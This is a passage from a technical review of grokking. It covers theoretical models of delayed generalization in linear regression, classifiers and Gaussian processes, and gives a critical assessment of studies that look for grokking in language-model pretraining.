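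In this model, enlarging the student's initial weights has the same effect as lowering the threshold. Multiplying the weights by α multiplies both losses by (1 + α²)/2 on average, so making them nine times larger is equivalent to dividing the threshold by 41. Generalization comes later only because the loss has further to fall. This equivalence does not carry over directly to tasks such as MNIST, where accuracy does not depend on the loss alone.

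Levi and colleagues also checked their equations against networks with one hidden layer. The predicted curves matched those of a linear network and were a good approximation for a nonlinear one with 200 tanh neurons. Training in such a wide network can be lazy, meaning that its features barely change, so the match doesn't show that the equations hold when features change substantially.

### A proof for ridge regression

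When a model has more features than training examples, gradient descent alone never removes some errors, but weight decay can. *To Grok Grokking* (Xu, Vardi and Safran, 2026) proves that grokking occurs in this setting, which statisticians call ridge regression.

Their simplest case is a teacher that always outputs 0. With *n* examples and *m* features, the data can affect at most *n* directions of the student's weights. In the other *m* − *n* or more directions, the training loss has no gradient, so only weight decay shrinks the random initial weights, multiplying them by 1 − ηλ at each update (λ is the decay strength). The student soon outputs 0 on the training inputs, but the leftover weights still cause errors on new inputs.

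The general theorem covers any teacher that the model can represent exactly, with weights θ* and no noise in the answers. Its other assumptions are:

- The feature vectors have length at most *b*, and the learning rate is below 1/(λ + *b*²).
- The initial weights θ₀ are random, with variance ν₀² each.
- The number of examples is at least of order *b*⁴‖θ*‖⁴/ε², times a factor for the required certainty.
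- The number of features exceeds the number of examples by a sufficient margin, which depends on the teacher's size relative to the initial weights.
- Weight decay is small enough for the student to reach a training error of ε.

Xu and colleagues then prove that three stages all occur with high probability. Let *c* ≥ ε be a test error that still counts as poor.

1. The training error falls below ε for good by update *t*₁, where *t*₁ ≤ *n* ln(6*b*²‖θ₀‖²/ε) / (2η*s*). Here *s* measures how strongly the training set covers the weakest direction that it covers at all.
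2. The test error stays above *c* until update *t*₂, where *t*₂ ≥ ln[(*m* − *n*)ν₀² / (2(√(*c*/*v*) + ‖θ*‖)²)] / (4ηλ). Here *v* is the smallest mean square of the features along any direction, over all possible inputs.
3. The test error eventually falls to ε or lower and stays there.

The bound on the fitting time *t*₁ does not depend on the weight decay λ, but halving λ doubles the lower bound on the generalization time *t*₂, so a small enough λ produces a delay of any length. Larger initial weights increase both bounds logarithmically, and the bound on *t*₂ grows faster when λ is small. In experiments, using fewer training examples lengthened the delay by making the training error fall sooner, while adding features had little effect.

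The default experiment used 100 examples, 1,000 features, a learning rate of 1, a weight decay of 0.0001 and an error threshold of 0.01. A version of the bounds for normally distributed features puts *t*₁ at no more than about 1,500 updates and *t*₂ at no less than about 12,000. With a tenth of the weight decay, the lower bound on *t*₂ rises to about 120,000.

In this experiment, the student can meet the criterion for generalization, a test error below 0.01, without learning anything about the teacher. The teacher's weights have length 1 and each feature has a variance of 1/1,000, so a model that always answers 0 has a test error of only 0.001. The student can therefore pass the threshold just by losing its random initial weights.

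The check on nonlinear networks has a similar weakness. Xu and colleagues trained both layers of a ReLU network with 1,000 hidden neurons on 50 examples. The two times depended on the settings in qualitatively the same way as in ridge regression, but the target was again 0 for every input, so the network had no useful features to learn. Proving grokking through the change from lazy to rich training remains an open problem, according to the paper.

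### Why training lingers near a critical point

The linear regression student does not grok in the strict sense, because its test loss never rises. *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (Beck, Levi and Bar Sinai, 2025) describes a linear classifier whose test loss rises before it falls.

The classifier has to separate two classes that differ in one useful coordinate, which is +μ for one class and −μ for the other. The other *d* coordinates are random noise. It trains by gradient descent on the logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy, with no weight decay. Let *a* be the useful coordinate's contribution to the score of the correct class, *S* the weights on the noise, and σ the standard deviation of each noise coordinate. On new inputs,

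test accuracy = Φ(*a* / (σ‖*S*‖))

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. Perfect accuracy requires *a* to become far larger than the total effect of the noise.

Long-run test accuracy depends on whether the noise coordinates alone could classify every training example correctly. In large samples, they almost always can if *d*/*N* is above 1/2, and almost never can if it is below. Above 1/2, *a* and the noise weights grow forever in a fixed proportion, and test accuracy stays below 100%. Below 1/2, the noise weights settle at a finite size while *a* keeps growing, so test accuracy approaches 100%.

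Just below 1/2, the noise is almost enough to classify the training set, and its weights settle at a very large but finite size. If the noise is also strong relative to μ, they get there quickly. The classifier then fits its training set mainly through noise, and its confident errors on new inputs raise the test loss. Recovery is slow because *a* grows only with the logarithm of the number of updates, so each increase of 1 in *a* multiplies the training time by about 2.7.

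Beck and colleagues reduce the problem to two training points, which makes the effect easy to calculate. In units of the noise, the limiting weight is

*S*∞ = ln(1/(1 − 2*r*)) / (2(1 − *r*)), with *r* = *d*/*N*

This is 1.3 for *r* = 0.4, 3.8 for *r* = 0.49 and 6.2 for *r* = 0.499. If the noise weight settles quickly, reaching 95% test accuracy takes roughly 100 times as long at *r* = 0.49 as at 0.4, and about 50 times as long at 0.499 as at 0.49. Physicists call this critical slowing down. Near the point where one stable solution replaces another, the loss is almost flat between them, so the weights take a long time to leave the old solution.

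#### The interpolation threshold as a general explanation

Beck and colleagues conjecture that grokking generally occurs near such critical points. They point out that their critical ratio of 1/2 plays the same role as the ratio of 1 in linear regression, since each marks the point where a model can start to fit its training set without generalizing.

Grokking in the broad sense can occur away from this threshold. The ridge regression model groks with ten times as many features as examples. *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models* (Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan, 2026) gives another example, a linear classifier whose two classes have a fixed gap between them.

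In that model, the best boundary passes through the origin, so the bias (a constant added to every score) should be negligible compared with the weights. Late in training, the examples closest to the boundary (the support vectors) determine almost all of the gradient. If one class has more support vectors, the bias moves away from zero, which can lower test accuracy even after the training set is fitted. The weights keep growing while the bias stays bounded, so the boundary slowly moves back toward the origin. The delay before test accuracy recovers depends on the imbalance in support vectors, and it can occur even when the classes are far from inseparable.

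It is also unclear what the threshold would be in modular arithmetic. Networks trained on these tasks can fit random answers, so they have ample capacity to memorize. The critical dataset size is a closer counterpart, since Power and colleagues found the longest delays near it. But this resemblance does not show that a nearly flat loss causes those delays. Beck and colleagues leave tasks with a finite set of possible inputs to future work.

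### Gaussian processes and spurious inputs

In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) looked for grokking in Gaussian processes, which predict the value at a new point from the values at similar training points. Training adjusts settings such as the lengthscale, which determines how close two points must be to count as similar. The training objective rewards a good fit and penalizes complexity.

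Late generalization appeared on a simple two-class task and on a parity task with 3 relevant coordinates and 37 spurious ones, using five seeds for each. Removing the complexity penalty eliminated it. In a third task, a Gaussian process was fitted to a sine wave from three different starting settings. It grokked only when those settings fitted the data well but were too complex.

Miller and colleagues also produced delayed generalization in linear regression, but only with an unusual setup. The model had two training points and four inputs, *x*, *x*², *x*³ and sin(100*x*), of which only *x* was useful. Its initial weights were 0.0005 on *x* and 0.9 on each of the other inputs. Validation accuracy did not always reach 100%, and there was no grokking without weight decay. This run shows that late generalization is possible in such a model, but gives little evidence of how often it occurs.

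In the experiment most relevant to modular arithmetic, Miller and colleagues trained a neural network with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons on six tasks, each with two input numbers and a modulus of 7. They appended 10 to 40 random bits, unrelated to the answer, to each input. They trained with plain stochastic gradient descent and weight decay, and measured the gap between fitting and generalizing.

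The gap grew roughly exponentially with the number of added bits. Adding bits can therefore lengthen the delay without changing the rule the network has to learn. The paper's explanation is that spurious inputs create many complex solutions that fit the training data, while the number of simple ones stays about the same. A small range of input lengths can't establish that the growth is exponential.

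The linear regression equations also predict a longer delay when an experimenter adds coordinates but not examples, as long as *d* stays below *N*. They don't predict that the delay grows exponentially, and in that model generalization fails altogether once *d* exceeds *N*. Both results suggest checking a dataset for irrelevant inputs before attributing a long delay to the difficulty of the rule.

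### Similar curves with different causes

Gning and Dohmatob built a model in which one can observe the useful and the useless part of a solution separately. Each input contains one core feature, equal to the label (+1 or −1) times a small signal strength ε, and *d* nuisance features that are pure noise. The model's output is

*f*(*x*) = *uv* × (core feature) + *w* · (nuisance features)

with *u*, *v* and *w* as the learned weights. Because the core weight is a product, it grows slowly from a small start, while the nuisance weights adjust quickly. Test accuracy is Φ(θ/‖*w*‖), where θ = ε*uv* is the core's contribution to the output.

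A long stretch of high training accuracy and low test accuracy can then arise in several ways:

| Situation | Core contribution θ | Nuisance weights | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer nuisance features than examples, weak weight decay | Grows slowly towards a high level | Shrink as θ grows | Reaches the target late |
| The same, strong weight decay | Stops at too low a level | Remain too large relative to θ | Never reaches the target |
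| Almost as many nuisance features as examples, weak weight decay | Approaches 1 | Cause errors long after θ is high | Reaches the target later still |
| The same, strong weight decay | Approaches 1 | Never become small enough | Never reaches the target |

With 400 examples and 360 nuisance features, θ has to reach about 0.83 before test accuracy reaches 95%. At a signal strength of 0.01, θ reaches that value without weight decay, but a weight decay of 0.001 prevents it. This is the reverse of the ridge regression result, where weight decay eventually removes the errors.

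When the number of nuisance features approaches the number of examples, learning the core feature is no longer enough. Gning and Dohmatob calculate an additional delay of ½ ln(*n*/(*n* − *d*)) times the time scale on which θ grows. For 400 examples and 395 nuisance features, the delay is about 2.2 times that time scale. An experimenter who saw only the accuracy curves could mistake this delay for slow learning of the core feature, although θ might already be close to 1.

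The curves in all four situations can look alike until test accuracy rises. Telling them apart requires measuring θ and the nuisance weights directly, or changing a setting that should affect the situations differently. For example, raising the initial value of θ should shorten the delay by an amount proportional to the increase in its logarithm.

### What the models share with modular arithmetic

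Critics can object that these models share only the shape of the curves with modular addition. Their inputs already contain the useful features, and training only has to adjust how much each one counts. Gning and Dohmatob acknowledge that their model does not have to discover its core feature. They suggest sparse parities, where a network does have to discover it, as a natural next step.

No linear model can solve modular addition from the usual inputs. Such a model gives each answer *c* to the pair (*a*, *b*) the score *A*(*a*, *c*) + *B*(*b*, *c*). Over the whole table, the scores of the correct answers have the same total as the scores of the answers that are one too high, because in both cases each *a* occurs with each answer exactly once, and so does each *b*. The correct answers therefore can't all score higher than those wrong ones. A successful model needs features that combine the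 two numbers, such as the waves in the running example.

Miller and colleagues define grokking by performance alone and accept both gradual and sudden improvements. This definition doesn't exclude linear models or Gaussian processes just because they don't learn features. They also reject the complaint that their linear setup is contrived, arguing that grokking does not appear under normal circumstances anyway.

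Under a stricter definition of grokking, in which test loss must rise before it falls, linear regression no longer qualifies. The logistic classifier near its critical point still does, and it learns no features either, so the curves alone are not evidence of feature learning. These models do not show, however, that the delay in modular addition has the same cause as the delay in a linear model.

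The comparison may hold for only part of the training that Nanda and colleagues measured. The memorized answers that fade during the cleanup phase resemble the leftover weights in ridge regression and the nuisance weights in Gning and Dohmatob's model. But the long circuit-formation phase before cleanup has no counterpart in a model whose features are fixed.

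## Looking for grokking in language-model pretraining

Late generalization occurs in linear models far simpler than the transformers that learn modular addition. Researchers have also looked for it in the pretraining of language models, which are much larger. In pretraining, a network learns to predict each token (a word or part of a word) in a very large text collection from the tokens before it.

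### Why pretraining is a poor control

Pretraining usually goes through its text about once, so it looks like full-scale training on fresh data. In that kind of training, a late improvement can't be due to overfitting on repeated examples.

Some text repeats even in a single pass over the training data. If a licence notice appears on 1,000 web pages, the model trains on it 1,000 times, and some benchmark questions may also be in the training text. The data also mixes prose, code, mathematics and other kinds of text, so the average loss can stay flat while the loss on one kind falls and the loss on another rises.

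Grokking is also hard to identify from benchmarks because they test whether a language model can solve problems or write working programs, while pretraining teaches it to predict tokens. A low benchmark score may mean that the model has only memorized its training text, that it lacks a skill rarely needed to predict that text, or that it doesn't follow the format of the question. Measuring the generalization delay requires the same accuracy measure on training and test examples, and pretraining provides no training accuracy to compare with a benchmark score.

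### Ten checkpoints of one model

Li, Fan and Zhou (2026) nevertheless report in *Grokking in Pretraining?* that grokking occurs in pretraining. They studied OLMoE, an open language model with 7 billion weights and publicly available checkpoints from throughout its training. Their procedure had six steps.

1. They took ten evenly spaced checkpoints, from update 5,000 to about update 1,100,000.
2. They drew 10,000 training texts from each of four domains (mathematics, code, commonsense and organic chemistry) and computed the loss on each text at every checkpoint.
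3. They counted a text as memorized from the first checkpoint after which its loss stayed at or below a threshold ε and within δ of its final value. They set δ to 0.05 and chose ε for each domain so that 20–25% of the texts qualified before the last checkpoint.
4. They fine-tuned each checkpoint for three epochs on instructions with answers, so that it could respond to benchmark questions. They used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.
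5. They removed the 10% of benchmark questions that a detection method rated most likely to be in the training data. They dated each remaining question by the checkpoint from which the model answered it correctly, with a mean accuracy above 80% and at most one later error.
6. They grouped texts by date and questions by date. A separate model turned both into vectors, and a matching algorithm paired each group of texts with one group of questions so that the total similarity was as high as possible.

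Across whole domains, the loss settled at different times for different texts. Li and colleagues conclude that pretraining does not show the classic pattern, in which a network memorizes most of its training data at about the same time and later solves most test items together. They claim "local grokking" instead, and illustrate it with four matched pairs from mathematics:

| Loss on the texts settled at update | Accuracy on the matched questions settled at update | Delay in updates |
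|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 125,000 | 120,000 |
| 125,000 | 490,000 | 365,000 |
| 245,000 | 615,000 | 370,000 |
| 370,000 | 855,000 | 485,000 |

In each pair, accuracy on the questions jumps long after the loss on the texts levels off. Li and colleagues add that the delay was longer for texts whose loss leveled off later, which they attribute to harder material. The checkpoints are about 120,000 updates apart, so each delay is only approximate, and the first delay could be anything from almost zero to 125,000 updates.

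### Steps that the grouping creates

The flat losses and the jumps in accuracy follow from how Li and colleagues chose the groups. A text belongs to the group for update 125,000 only if its loss stays within 0.05 of its final value from then on, so the group's average loss has to be flat after that update. For the update-5,000 group, the loss has to be flat across all ten checkpoints, so the last 99.5% of pretraining made almost no difference to the loss on these texts.

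Grouping questions by the date their answers switch from wrong to right also turns gradual improvement into jumps. Suppose each question switches only once, and the dates are spread evenly over training. Accuracy on the whole benchmark then rises in a straight line, but each group's accuracy jumps from 0% to 100% on its date.

A jump can appear even when the model learns nothing. Suppose a model guesses at random on questions with two possible answers. If we ignore the one error that the rule allows, one question in 16 would be wrong at update 735,000 and right at all three later checkpoints. The average accuracy of that group would be about 50% up to update 615,000, 0% at 735,000 and 100% afterwards. Real mathematics questions are much harder to guess, but selecting questions this way can still exaggerate a jump whenever the measurements are noisy. Researchers could avoid this by using one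 fine-tuning run to identify when each question was learned and another to plot accuracy.

### What the matching adds

The selection rules do not determine which texts go with which questions, so the evidence for a delay depends on the matching algorithm. It always returns the pairing with the highest total similarity, even if every other pairing is nearly as good. Li and colleagues vary several thresholds and settings in their appendices, but they do not compare their results with those from random pairings.

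A rough version of that comparison assumes one group of questions for each of the ten checkpoints and assigns four of them at random to the four groups of texts. The average delay would then be about 366,000 updates, or about 305,000 if no questions settle at the last checkpoint. The four published delays average 335,000. In about a quarter of random pairings, all four delays would be positive. Li and colleagues focused on texts whose loss settled early, because these leave more checkpoints to observe afterwards. One would therefore expect long positive delays from pairing these groups of texts with groups of questions from the whole of training.

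The order of the pairs is harder to get by chance. The later the loss on the texts settled, the later accuracy on the matched questions settled, and four random pairs would fall into that order one time in 24. This is modest evidence, and it is weaker if the researchers picked the four pairs from a larger set. The order could also arise because easy texts and easy questions resemble each other and both settle early, without the model having memorized the texts first and drawn on them later.

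### Low loss on text the model has not read

When a model makes little more than one pass through its data, its loss on a text can settle before it has trained on that text. If the sampled texts were spread evenly over training, the model had trained on only about 0.5% of them by update 5,000 and about a third by update 370,000. Most texts in the earliest group were therefore counted as memorized before the model had trained on them, unless the loss criterion is much more likely to select texts it had already trained on.

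Li and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that low loss on unseen data reflects "the interpolation or composition of learned data" and that earlier studies might have counted it as generalization. Low loss on a text outside the training data is evidence against memorization, as the term is usually used.

Even for texts the model has read, the threshold is lenient. In the chemistry domain, Li and colleagues tested thresholds (ε) from 1.5 to 2.0 and found similar changes inside the model across that range. A loss of 1.5 per token corresponds to a typical probability of about 22% for the correct token, and a loss of 2.0 to about 14%. By contrast, Stanford AI Lab's *What is verbatim memorization?* uses the term for generating long sequences that exactly match training text. At an average loss of 1.5, the chance of producing a given 50-token passage by random sampling is less than one in 10³².

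The natural control is held-out text from the same sources as the training data. Memorization would appear as a lower loss on the training text than on the held-out text, and grokking in the strict sense would require the held-out loss to rise before it falls. Li and colleagues report a validation loss, but they compute it on different datasets, such as competition mathematics instead of web mathematics, and use it only in correlations with benchmark accuracy. They argue that test loss is no longer ideal because it measures the match between tokens, while benchmarks measure whether an answer is right. That is a reason to report benchmarks as well, but only held-out loss is directly comparable to training loss.

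### Routing after the loss has settled

Li and colleagues also looked for changes inside the model. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many small subnetworks called experts, and a router gives some more weight than others for each token. A text's pathway is the list of experts it mainly uses in each layer. To find these experts, they averaged the routing weights over the text's tokens, then added experts from the highest weight down until their combined weight exceeded 70%.

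The first measure, pathway distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text's pathway into another's. At the start of training, most texts used nearly the same experts. Pathways then diverged, and they became more similar again after the loss settled. The change was small, since the average distance over all four domains stayed between roughly 525 and 555 edits.

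The second measure, pathway consistency, compares the experts that one text uses in neighbouring layers. Each expert has a vector in its router, and **e**_ℓ is the average of these vectors in layer ℓ, weighted by how much the text uses each expert. With *L* layers, the published formula is

*C* = 1 − (1/(*L* − 1)) Σ_ℓ cos(**e**_ℓ, **e**_ℓ₊₁) / (largest such cosine)

According to both this formula and the accompanying text, a higher *C* means that neighbouring layers are less similar. But Li and colleagues report that consistency rises during training and correlates positively with accuracy, so their tables presumably use the opposite sign.

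The correlations with benchmark accuracy over the checkpoints were:

| Measure | Mathematics | Code | Commonsense | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathway distance | −0.95 | −0.93 | −0.98 | −0.93 |
| Pathway consistency | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Training loss | −0.04 | −0.07 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Validation loss on other datasets | 0.48 | 0.55 | −0.58 | −0.33 |

These figures come from very few checkpoints, because Li and colleagues used only those after accuracy began its sustained rise. All the rank correlations they report for mathematics are values that four checkpoints with one tie would produce. In such a short series, almost anything that changes steadily correlates with rising accuracy, including the number of updates, which the comparison omits.

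Jeffares and van der Schaar used a deliberately absurd theory to show that a measure can track test performance without explaining grokking. They rounded a network's weights, counted the prime numbers among them, and found that this count tracked test performance in an example of grokking without using test labels. A measure therefore needs to predict the results of new runs or pass a test it could have failed.

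The routing measures did pass some such tests. If all texts had come to use the same experts, distances between mathematics and code texts should also have fallen, but they fluctuated without a downward trend. Routing entropy, which measures how evenly a text uses the experts, explained only about 6% of the variation in pathway distance. The decline also remained with cut-offs of 50%, 60% and 80% instead of 70%.

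Li and colleagues then trained nanoMoE, a smaller model with 55 million weights, on about 25 billion tokens of web text. Distance again fell and consistency rose after the loss had settled, and both correlated with scores on four commonsense benchmarks. nanoMoE answered the benchmark questions without fine-tuning, so fine-tuning can't explain those correlations. Unlike the earlier experiment, this one did not match texts with questions.

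The routing results are stronger evidence than the matched curves because the selection rules use only the loss and so do not force pathways to become more similar. OLMoE evidently keeps reorganizing its computations after the loss on a text has settled. That does not establish a change from memorization to generalization, because pathways for held-out texts might have changed in the same way. The paper's theoretical bound does not resolve this either, because it assumes a fixed router and nearly lazy training, whereas the observed change is in the routing itself.

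### Copying from context

In *Language Models "Grok" to Copy*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested only the ability to copy text from earlier in the input. They trained a language model with 162 million weights on 40 billion tokens of ordinary text. The test input consisted of 50 sequences of random tokens, followed by the first 12 tokens of one of them. The model had to continue that sequence, which it could do only by finding the remaining tokens earlier in the input.

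Lv and colleagues compare the emergence of copying ability in a language model to grokking, since the ability appeared long after the model seemed to have fitted its training data. Training loss levelled off after about 5 billion tokens, but copying accuracy was still low at 10 billion and surged at 15 billion.

Their most useful control was batch size, because changing it separates the effect of more updates from that of more data. The researchers trained three models from the same initial weights, using half the usual batch size, the usual size, and twice the usual size. All three learned to copy after around 38,000 updates, by which point the model with the largest batches had trained on four times as many tokens as the one with the smallest. At a fixed batch size, a higher learning rate made the surge happen earlier. Copying in these runs therefore depended much more on how much the optimizer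 had changed the weights than on how much text the model had processed.

Lv and colleagues count this as another similarity to grokking because, they say, the amount of data does not affect how quickly grokking occurs. But Power and colleagues found that the delay grew rapidly as the training set shrank. The two experiments also vary different things. A smaller batch reduces how much text the model has read after a given number of updates, whereas a smaller training set makes the same examples recur more often.

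Randomly switching off 10% of attention connections made the surge come earlier, at 10 billion tokens instead of 15 billion. Both this and weight decay, another regularizer, raised the final accuracy. Regularization can improve many kinds of training, so these results do not show that the surge was grokking.

The flat training loss is weak evidence that the model had finished learning to copy from its training text, because that loss averages over everything the model predicts. Lv and colleagues recognize this and also measure how well the model uses context in ordinary text. This second measure stopped changing after about 4,000 updates, or 1.85 billion tokens, well before the surge. They infer that copying on the training data had reached its limit by then.

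However, ordinary text may require only easier kinds of copying, in which meaning and grammar help to predict the next word, as they cannot in a string of random tokens. The delay may therefore be between learning an easy and a hard version of the same skill, rather than between fitting seen examples and generalizing to unseen ones from the same source. Lv and colleagues could check this by inserting random repeated sequences into the training text and comparing accuracy on those with accuracy on new ones.

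Lv and colleagues found that induction heads, which do this copying, formed first in shallow layers and then in deeper ones. Such heads can also form without overfitting. Nanda and colleagues saw them form during a sudden drop in loss on fresh data. Until someone measures a gap in performance between seen and held-out examples, "abrupt learning" is a better description of the copying result than "grokking".

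### Comparing exposed and unexposed phrases

Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (*A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, 2026) argue that Li and colleagues' use of fine-tuning makes it unclear whether the observed changes come from pretraining alone, and that Li and colleagues' definition of grokking relies on training loss without a validation split. Their own design scores both sides of the comparison the same way.

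They used BLiMP, a collection of nearly identical sentence pairs in which one sentence is grammatical and the other is not. A model is correct if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing yields 50% and the test needs no fine-tuning. For each pair, they extracted a critical phrase, the stretch of words containing the error and the context needed to recognize it. In "the cats near the door sleeps", it would run from "cats" to "sleeps".

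They then trained models with 35, 60 and 130 million weights for 2,000 updates on about 200 million tokens of web text, saving a checkpoint every 100 updates. A pair belonged to the exposed group if either version of its critical phrase appeared word for word in that text, and to the unexposed group otherwise. The delay is the number of updates between the exposed group reaching 80% accuracy and the unexposed group reaching it.

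Muckatira and colleagues checked whether any division of the pairs would produce such a delay by reassigning them at random 1,000 times, keeping the group sizes the same. The *p*-value is (*c* + 1)/1,001, where *c* is the number of random divisions that gave a delay at least as long as the real one. Six types of grammatical rule passed their earlier filters, which removed rules that the models learned too soon or not at all. For five of the six, the delay was significant in at least two of three seeds of the 60-million-weight model. The sixth, a form of determiner-noun agreement, had no delay in any seed.

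The matched groups in OLMoE lack this kind of comparison. The comparison makes chance an unlikely explanation for the delays, but exposure was not random. Phrases that occur in a sample of web text tend to contain common words, and a model may learn to handle common words sooner even if it memorizes nothing. Randomly reassigning the pairs breaks the links with both word frequency and exposure, so it cannot separate their effects. To do so, the researchers could compare exposed and unexposed pairs with equally common words, or delete a random selection of critical phrases from the training text.

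A pair counts as exposed if its phrase appears anywhere in the 2,000 updates, even if the model had already learned to judge the pair correctly by then. Recording when each phrase appears would show whether accuracy rises before or after exposure.

Muckatira and colleagues call their result an analogue of grokking, and it differs substantially from grokking itself. The models improve sooner on familiar phrases, but nothing in the design requires them to fit those phrases perfectly or to get worse on the others. For most of the rules, the models also got much better at predicting the unexposed phrases during the delay, whereas test loss in the running example hardly changes for thousands of epochs before it drops.

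### The dispute over practical relevance

Jeffares and van der Schaar doubt that grokking matters in practice. They argue that it typically appears only on small algorithmic datasets or with very large initial weights, that it weakens as the dataset grows, and that attempts to observe it in realistic settings have failed. They also cite work showing that unusual input encodings can induce it, and that it looks striking largely because accuracy is what gets plotted.

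They still see value in grokking research when it tests general theories of how networks learn, and they credit it with exposing the numerical problems of the softmax. They object to narrow explanations of a curve that practitioners rarely encounter.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers are running out of high-quality human text, and suggests that much longer training could move a model from memorization to understanding without new data. Its evidence for this comes from small algorithmic tasks.

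The studies of OLMoE, copying and grammar can't test that suggestion, because none of them repeats a fixed body of text for many epochs. Repeating text as many times as the original grokking experiments repeated their data would take a lot of compute. Training on even the copying study's 40 billion tokens 1,000 times would mean processing 40 trillion, and Power and colleagues' division run repeated its training set far more often than that. Charton and Kempe's results support moderate repetition on some mathematical tasks, but they did not observe delayed generalization.

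A convincing counterexample to Jeffares and van der Schaar would need ordinary initial weights, natural text, and training and test items from the same source. Researchers could write several thousand questions of one type, insert a random half into the pretraining text a known number of times, and withhold the rest. They would measure loss and accuracy on all the questions at every checkpoint, without sorting them by when the model learned them.

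If accuracy on both halves rose together, however late and suddenly, the model would have shown abrupt learning. If it learned the inserted questions first and the withheld ones only later, it would have grokked in the strict sense. Varying the number of insertions would show how much repetition the delay requires and whether ordinary pretraining reaches that level.
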